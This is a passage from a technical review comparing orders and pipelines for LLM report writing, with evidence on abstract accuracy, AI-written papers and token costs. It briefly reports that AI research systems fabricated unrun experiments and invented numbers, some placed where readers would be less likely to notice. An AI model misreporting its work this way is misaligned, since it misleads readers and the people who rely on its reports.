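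Diffusion models also require a maximum length to be set before generation starts. *Block Diffusion* (2025) removes this requirement by generating one block after another, with diffusion inside each block. This makes long documents possible, but the blocks are again written in reading order, so an abstract in the first block is final before the model begins the second.

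## Quality and cost compared

No published study seems to have had one model write the same reports in both orders and compared the openings. The closest evidence about quality comes from checks on human-written abstracts and on papers that AI systems wrote from start to finish. Costs are easier to compare because anyone can count the input and output tokens each method uses.

### How well human abstracts match their papers

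Human-written openings are an imperfect standard. *Accuracy of data in abstracts of published research articles* (Pitkin, Branagan and Burmeister, 1999) compared abstracts with their articles in six medical journals, including the *BMJ*, the *Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Depending on the journal, 18% to 68% of abstracts gave data that conflicted with the body or didn't appear there.

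Pitkin and colleagues took 44 articles from each journal and checked every piece of information in the abstract against the text, tables and figures, allowing for proper rounding. They found 104 of the 264 abstracts (39%) deficient. Data conflicted with the body in 75 abstracts and were missing from the body in 54, with 25 abstracts counted in both totals. A second examiner rechecked 42 abstracts and agreed with the first on 38. The rates for single journals are rough, and the true rate for the worst one could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 82%.

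Many of the faults were small. One abstract described "42 consecutive patients" when researchers had approached 44 in a row and two had declined. Other faults could mislead a doctor. One abstract gave 15-year survival as 48% when the body of the paper gave it as 58%.

More than a quarter of these abstracts contradicted the body of the paper. Nobody recorded when the authors wrote them, but if they worked like most of the students in Cheng's survey, they wrote the abstract after the body. In an earlier randomised trial, Pitkin and Branagan gave authors specific instructions about the accuracy of the abstract when asking them to revise a paper, and the instructions did not prevent these faults. Pitkin and colleagues concluded that journal staff should check every abstract line by line. A developer who relies on a prompt instruction to be accurate should at least test whether it works any better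 on a model.

The study measures agreement and detects some unsupported claims, but it doesn't measure coverage. Pitkin and colleagues acknowledge that whether the abstract includes the important findings is at least as important.

The inconsistency rate varies by field. Li, Abbade and colleagues (2017), in *A scoping review of comparisons between abstracts and full reports*, collected 17 studies with a median inconsistency rate of 39%, the same as Pitkin's overall figure. But 11 of them compared conference abstracts with papers published later, sometimes years later, and the research may have changed in between. Only six compared an abstract with the body of the same article, and one of these found deficient abstracts in 13% of 400 psychology articles.

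Another of the six, by Boutron, looked at overclaiming in reports of 72 clinical trials whose main outcome showed no statistically significant effect. As Li and colleagues summarise it, 58% of the abstracts had "spin" in their conclusions, for example by stressing a benefit that the trial had not shown. Every number in such an abstract can be right. The authors knew the result when they wrote the abstract, so not knowing what the body said can't explain the spin.

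Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, measured the strength of claims on a much larger scale. He gave GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, the full text of articles from eight journals and asked it to rate from 1 to 10 how strongly the authors claimed their main result in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusion. He dropped articles without all three scores, which left 14,149.

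In six of the eight journals, those covering healthcare, chemistry, electronics, agronomy, sustainability and a branch of mathematics, the discussion made weaker claims than the abstract or conclusion. In the humanities and social science journals, the three sections made about equally strong claims. The abstract made the strongest claims in some journals, such as the healthcare one, and the conclusion did in others.

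The conclusion also tends to be bolder than the discussion, even though it comes afterward and restates findings already qualified there at length. A likely reason is that the opening and the conclusion are both short, and "may", "in this sample" and "under these conditions" are easy words to cut. If so, writing the opening last doesn't prevent overclaiming, because those words are easy to cut from any summary.

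Thelwall used one model and did not compare its scores with human judgments. He argues that he didn't need to, since he was asking how a language model would read the claims. The lack of human scores matters more if the question is whether abstracts really overclaim. The model was given all three sections in a single prompt, and it may be biased towards scoring abstracts as bold. A bolder abstract also isn't always wrong, because authors can be too cautious in their discussion sections.

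Body text written by people also contains mistakes. *Beyond fabrication*, a 2026 study of numbers in AI-written papers, reports that a tool called statcheck recomputed about 250,000 p-values in psychology papers from the statistics printed beside them and found at least one inconsistency in about half of the papers.

### Papers that AI systems wrote

In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) ran Lu's system on a topic they chose, recommender systems that use less energy. Seven of their twelve ideas led to working experiments and a manuscript. Four of the seven manuscripts contained wrong or invented numbers, and four had structural faults, such as missing figures, repeated sections or an unfilled "Conclusions Here" placeholder.

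The model was the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, so these rates are out of date. They are also imprecise, because four in seven manuscripts is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 25% to 84%. That rate isn't comparable to Pitkin's 39%, because Beel and colleagues looked for wrong numbers anywhere in a manuscript, while Pitkin looked for abstracts that didn't match their bodies. If a manuscript gave the same invented figure in its abstract and body, Beel would count it as an error but Pitkin wouldn't.

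Some of the worst errors were made before the writing began. In one experiment, the code should have tried four settings but used the same one throughout, and the system never ran the method it was supposed to compare with. The results showed an improvement that Beel and colleagues call impossible. Writing the abstract from the finished body would not have fixed this, because the abstract would have accurately summarized the same results.

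Another manuscript called its algorithm energy-efficient because training time fell from 116 seconds to 115, although memory use rose. Text written last should not overclaim in this way. The system's automatic reviewer recommended rejecting all seven manuscripts but missed the most serious faults.

Later systems have made similar mistakes. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) found that papers written by the Jr. AI Scientist system described extra experiments that had never been run, even though the writing model's instructions explicitly prohibited this. The fabrications tended to appear in secondary analyses, where readers are less likely to notice them than in the main results. The papers also described findings that the figures didn't show.

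*Science or Slop?* is larger and more recent, and it measures how the parts of a paper fit together. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Science or Slop?*, collected 390 AI-generated papers and paired each with a human paper on a similar problem. Of the AI papers, 143 came from FARS, a system that runs its own experiments and writes them up, and 247 were submissions to Agents4Science 2025, whose authors were mainly AI systems. The researchers scored every paper on six patterns. Each score is the share of items that show the pattern, so for paper p

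s(p) = (items in p that show the pattern) / (all items in p that could show it)

Three of the patterns relate to the order of writing. The table shows how often the score alone was enough to identify the AI paper in a pair. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Pattern | What the score counts | AI paper identified |
|---|---|---|
| Missing cross-references | Sections, figures, tables and the like that no other section mentions | 90.5% |
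| Repetition | Sentences that mostly copy word sequences from an earlier section | 72.3% |
| Claims with no build-up | Key claims in the introduction whose supporting context comes after them | 58.6% |

The cross-reference score is by far the best of the three, and it is what one would expect from a system that writes sections separately, because a model that writes the discussion without the results in its prompt can't point to a particular table in them. But the measurement may exaggerate the difference. The researchers read the human papers from their source files, in which every cross-reference is explicit. For 229 of the Agents4Science papers they had only PDFs, so they reconstructed the references with software. They checked that this recovered nearly all the headings, but they don't report how many references it missed.

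Repetition is harder to connect with writing order because the score can't show which part of a paper the model wrote first. The software checks a paper from top to bottom and flags a sentence if at least half of it consists of eight-token sequences that also appear in an earlier section. If the same sentence appears in the abstract and the results, the software flags it in the results, whichever section the model wrote first.

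The score for claims with no build-up comes closest to the subject of order. One language model labels the important claims in the introduction. Another then looks for the sentence that best prepares the reader for each claim, by measuring how much more predictable the claim becomes once that sentence precedes it. For sentence j and claim i the measure is

pmi(j → i) = average over the tokens of i of [log p(token | j, earlier tokens of i) − log p(token | earlier tokens of i)]

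The software picks the sentence j with the highest value. If that sentence comes after the claim in the introduction, the claim counts as having no build-up.

This score of 58.6% is only slightly better than guessing, so human authors evidently state claims before their support too. Predictability is also a rough measure of support, because a later sentence that paraphrases a claim would make the claim very predictable without giving any reason to believe it. The measure covers only the introduction, so it can't detect a claim that the results section contradicts.

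Oh and colleagues also report gaps between the average AI paper and the average human one of 0.399 for repetition, 0.201 for missing cross-references and 0.200 for claims with no build-up. The repetition figure is hard to accept as a share of sentences. After one kind of editing, the average AI paper scored 0.400 below the human average. A share can't be negative, so the human average would have to be at least 40%, and the AI average before editing about 80% or more. It seems unlikely that two-fifths of the sentences in accepted papers mostly copy earlier sections, so the published gaps may be on some other scale.

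The human papers had all passed review at leading venues, while the AI papers could be of any quality, so some of the difference would probably also appear between good and bad human papers. Oh and colleagues found that their scores separate rejected from accepted submissions to a machine learning conference in every year from 2017 to 2025.

Neither Beel's study nor Oh's isolates the effect of writing order. Both examined finished papers from systems that differ from human authors in many other ways, and neither had a system write the same paper in a different order. They show that AI-written papers have faults that writing order could cause, but the cause could equally be weak experiments, short prompts or separate calls for each section.

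Oh and colleagues did vary the revision, having Claude Haiku 4.5 edit the AI papers for three rounds under different instructions. When they told it which patterns to remove, it sometimes removed them in ways that made the paper worse. In one paper, it cut a repeated sentence along with its four citations. In another, it filled the conclusion with pointers to three sections, three tables and two figures, most of which didn't support any particular claim.

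A more careful version added a second model, which compared every change with the original manuscript and the experiment records and undid any that these didn't support. The total gap over all six patterns fell to 0.519, compared with 1.395 for the best general instruction to improve the paper. Without the second model, 23% of editing rounds broke a safeguard, such as the rule against losing reported numbers. Anyone who checks an opening against its body could use the same design. One model call would edit the opening from a list of faults, and another would check each edit against the evidence and undo unsupported ones.

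A researcher could test writing order directly without much difficulty by giving one model the same sets of results, having it write each report both ways, and checking the openings against the bodies. *Paper Reconstruction Evaluation* (2026) supplies much of the method. GPT-5.4 extracts the checkable claims from each section of a generated paper and marks them as supported, neutral or contradictory. It also grades each contradiction as major, such as an invented result, or minor, such as an overly strong generalisation. A coding agent then rechecks each contradiction against the files of the original human-written paper. To test openings, the checker would instead compare their claims with the body of the same report. It would also have to list the body's main findings to measure how many of them the opening covers.

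The test would need far more than seven papers. A researcher would need roughly 290 independent reports written in each order to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the share of contradictory openings from 30% to 20%.

### Counting tokens

A method's cost depends mostly on how often the model has to reread the same text. Suppose a report has ten sections of 500 tokens each and a 200-token abstract, and draws on 10,000 tokens of sources. For simplicity, this example leaves out the instructions in the prompts.

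In one pass, the model reads the sources once and writes the abstract and all the sections. It reads 10,000 tokens and writes 5,200.

With body-first generation, the model reads the sources and writes the ten sections in one call, then reads the 5,000-token body and writes the abstract in a second call. Writing the abstract last adds 5,000 tokens of reading, for a total of 15,000, and the model still writes only 5,200.

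An outline costs much more if every section has its own call. Say the model first reads the sources and writes an outline of 300 tokens. It then writes the sections in turn, and for each one it rereads the sources, the outline and all the sections so far. Finally it writes the abstract from the finished body. With S tokens of sources, o of outline and n sections of m tokens, the model reads

S + n(S + o) + m · n(n − 1)/2 + nm

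tokens. The terms are the outline call, the sources and outline for every section, the earlier sections, and the body for the abstract. In the example they come to 10,000 + 103,000 + 22,500 + 5,000, or 140,500 tokens. The model writes 5,500.

Almost three-quarters of this reading is the section calls rereading the same 10,000 tokens of sources. Rereading the earlier sections matters more in long reports, because the tokens it takes grow with the square of the number of sections. They rise from 22,500 with ten sections to 95,000 with 20.

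Each call doesn't have to reread all the sources. The writing stage of *OmniScientist* (2026), a system that produces papers in several scientific fields, also expands an outline one section at a time, but each call gets only the part of the experiment record that belongs to its section. If every call in the example read a tenth of the sources, the total would fall from 140,500 tokens to 50,500. But a section can't use evidence that the software assigned to another one. WebWeaver's writer did better with such a restriction, so reading less need not lower the quality.

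### Caching and waiting

Providers can make rereading cheaper by caching. In an autoregressive model, the computation for each token depends only on that token and the ones before it. If two prompts begin with the same 10,000 tokens, the provider can therefore store the results for those tokens from the first call and reuse them in the second. The model then only has to process the tokens that follow.

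The model can reuse stored results only for the part of a prompt that matches an earlier one, from the first token to the first difference. A developer should therefore put the sources at the top of the prompt, then the outline, then the finished sections in the order the model wrote them, and the instruction for the next section at the bottom. If the instruction comes first, nothing after it matches. If the outline is revised halfway through, the sources still match, but the model has to process every finished section again. Stored results also expire, so a pipeline that waits a day for someone to approve the outline may lose them.

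In the example, 120,700 of the 140,500 tokens repeat the beginning of an earlier prompt, which leaves 19,800 new ones. If a cached token costs a tenth as much as a new one, reading all 140,500 tokens costs as much as reading about 31,900 new ones.

To compare total costs, suppose also that writing a token costs five times as much as reading one. Prices vary, but writing usually costs more. The table gives each cost as a multiple of the cost of one pass. For the waiting times, suppose that the model writes 50 tokens a second and that reading takes no time.

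| Method | Reads | Writes | Cost, no caching | Cost, with caching | Abstract begins after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 10,000 | 5,200 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 seconds |
| Body first | 15,000 | 5,200 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 100 seconds |
| Outline, sections in turn, then abstract | 140,500 | 5,500 | 4.7 | 1.6 | 106 seconds |
| Outline, sections in parallel, then abstract | 118,000 | 5,500 | 4.0 | 1.5 | 16 seconds |
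| Full draft in the reasoning, then the report | 10,000 | 10,200 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 100 seconds |

Body-first generation costs about 14% more than one pass. Drafting the whole report in hidden reasoning costs more than the outline pipeline with caching, because caching doesn't reduce the price of the extra writing.

The waiting time matters when the reader follows the text as it appears, as in a chat window. In one pass, the model writes the abstract first, so the reader can start at once. With body-first generation, the software must either hold the report back until the body is complete or show the body first and insert the abstract above it later. The complete report takes 104 seconds in both cases, so the wait is the same for someone who receives it as a file.

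Expanding the sections in parallel removes most of the delay. The abstract is then ready after 16 seconds and the whole report after 20. Skeleton-of-Thought used the same approach to speed up short answers by a factor of up to 2.39. However, sections expanded in parallel can't draw on one another.

Training a model can replace part of the cost of generating each report with an upfront cost. Zhang and colleagues argue that systems with several stages are expensive and that the later stages can drift away from the earlier ones. They trained their StructPO models to plan and write an introduction in a single pass, using special tokens to mark the stages, which makes each introduction cheaper to generate.

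All these sums are small compared with the cost of human time. Beel and colleagues paid OpenAI $42 for the whole run that led to their seven manuscripts, or $6 each, including the ideas, experiments and reviews. Each manuscript also took about three and a half hours of human work, mostly by an undergraduate. An extra call that saved someone a few minutes of checking the abstract would cost much less than the time it saved.

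### A measured benchmark

Ji and colleagues measured the total number of tokens that five methods read and wrote on the same ten topics. They ran each method with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and a local copy of Wikipedia from 2017.

| Method | Tokens per 1,000 words | Seconds per 1,000 words | Tokens per article | Words per article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple outline, then expansion | 2,400 | 25 | 25,300 | 10,769 |
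| One pass from retrieved sources | 6,100 | 48 | 8,300 | 1,414 |
| STORM | 16,200 | 35 | 65,000 | 4,176 |
| ConvergeWriter | 21,100 | 93 | 66,400 | 3,323 |
| OmniThink | 105,100 | 181 | 195,300 | 3,311 |

ConvergeWriter uses about three and a half times as many tokens per 1,000 words as one-pass generation, and eight times as many per article because its articles are longer. The per-word figure is more relevant to a buyer who needs a report of a certain length, and the per-article figure to one who just needs a question answered.

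The simple outline method uses well under half as many tokens per word as one pass, mainly because it spreads the tokens spent reading the sources over a very long text. In the test of claim support, the sources backed only 5.7% of its claims, so most of that text was of little use.

OmniThink's 105,100, by contrast, is misleadingly high. Ji and colleagues averaged the rates for the ten topics, so one very short article can dominate the result. Dividing OmniThink's total tokens by its total words gives about 59,000 per 1,000 words, which is still the highest of the five methods, but by a much smaller margin. For the other methods, the two calculations differ by about 5% or less. The same correction reduces OmniThink's time from 181 seconds to 104, not far above ConvergeWriter's 87.

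STORM produces 1,000 words faster than one-pass generation, despite using more than twice as many tokens, because it writes sections in parallel. Each method in the benchmark kept its own setup for running calls in parallel, so the times depend on implementation as well as on the method. The token counts don't convert directly into money because they combine input and output tokens and don't account for caching.

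The article lengths also suggest that ConvergeWriter's earlier average of 22,629 was in characters. That is 6.8 times the average of 3,323 words here, and an average English word with its space is close to that many characters, although the two averages come from different models.

Writing the introduction last accounts for very little of ConvergeWriter's computation. About 63% of its tokens go into finding, summarising and grouping the documents and writing the outline. These steps take some 155 calls per article, compared with about six for writing the article itself. To write the introduction, the model has to read a body of roughly 3,000 words, or some 4,000 tokens, which is about 6% of the total. The slowest step is reranking, in which a small model sorts the retrieved documents by relevance, and it takes 87 of the 289 seconds.

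ConvergeWriter uses more tokens than one-pass writing, and the Qwen judge scored it higher on 41 of 60 topics, lower on four and the same on 15. It is less clear how much a reader would notice the difference. Ji and colleagues had eight researchers compare 32 pairs of articles on the same four qualities that the judge scores, for a total of 128 comparisons. The judge had given both articles the same score in 57 of these. In the other 71, the researchers agreed with the judge 69% of the time. Agreement was highest for depth, at 78%, and lower for novelty, at 64%. Novelty accounts for most of ConvergeWriter's advantage over one-pass writing.

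Language models that judge whole papers can also overlook how the parts connect. In Oh's study, two automatic reviewers read the full text of each pair of papers, and the better one ranked the human paper higher only 68.5% of the time. Counting missing cross-references, which requires no model, identified the human paper much more often. A high overall score from an LLM judge is therefore weak evidence that a document's opening matches its body.

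### The methods side by side

The last table compares the methods on the three parts of write-last quality. An asterisk marks an entry not based on a test that scored the openings of full documents on that point. Most entries have an asterisk and are inferred instead from experiments on short answers, from faults in individual papers, or from what the model can read when it writes the opening.

The two body-first entries without an asterisk come from studies by Liebling and colleagues and by Xiao and colleagues, which tested introductions. Neither study had the same model write the introduction first for comparison, so even these entries don't show how much the order contributed.

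Costs are multiples of the cost of one pass in the worked example. In a range, the lower figure assumes caching. In the reasoning row, the lower figure is for a 300-token plan and the higher one is for a full draft.

| Method | Agrees with the body | Covers the main points | Claims no more than the body supports | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 28% of medical abstracts conflicted with the body | Unknown* | Abstract bolder than the discussion in six of eight journals, as scored by a model | Hours of work |
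| One pass | Poor if the model works out the results as it writes, better if the prompt contains them* | Only the points the model expects to make* | Poor, since the evidence comes later* | 1 |
| Outline first, opening before the sections | Good only if the outline contains worked-out results* | Misses whatever emerges during the writing* | Depends on the claims in the outline* | 1.5 to 4.9 |
| Outline first, opening and sections in parallel | As above, and the sections may conflict with one another* | Only what the outline mentions* | Depends on the claims in the outline* | 1.4 to 4.2 |
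| Body first | 47 of 52 claims matched the authors' introductions | Experts gave 3.99 out of 5, against 3.59 for the published introductions | Weakest point, with some titles that turned a correlation into a cause* | 1.1 |
| Outline, then body, then opening | Probably as good as body first* | Good if the last call reads the whole body* | No better than body first* | 1.5 to 4.7 |
| Reasoning, then the whole report | Good if the reasoning works out the results and the body keeps to them* | Depends on how much the reasoning covers* | Unknown* | 1.0 to 1.7 |
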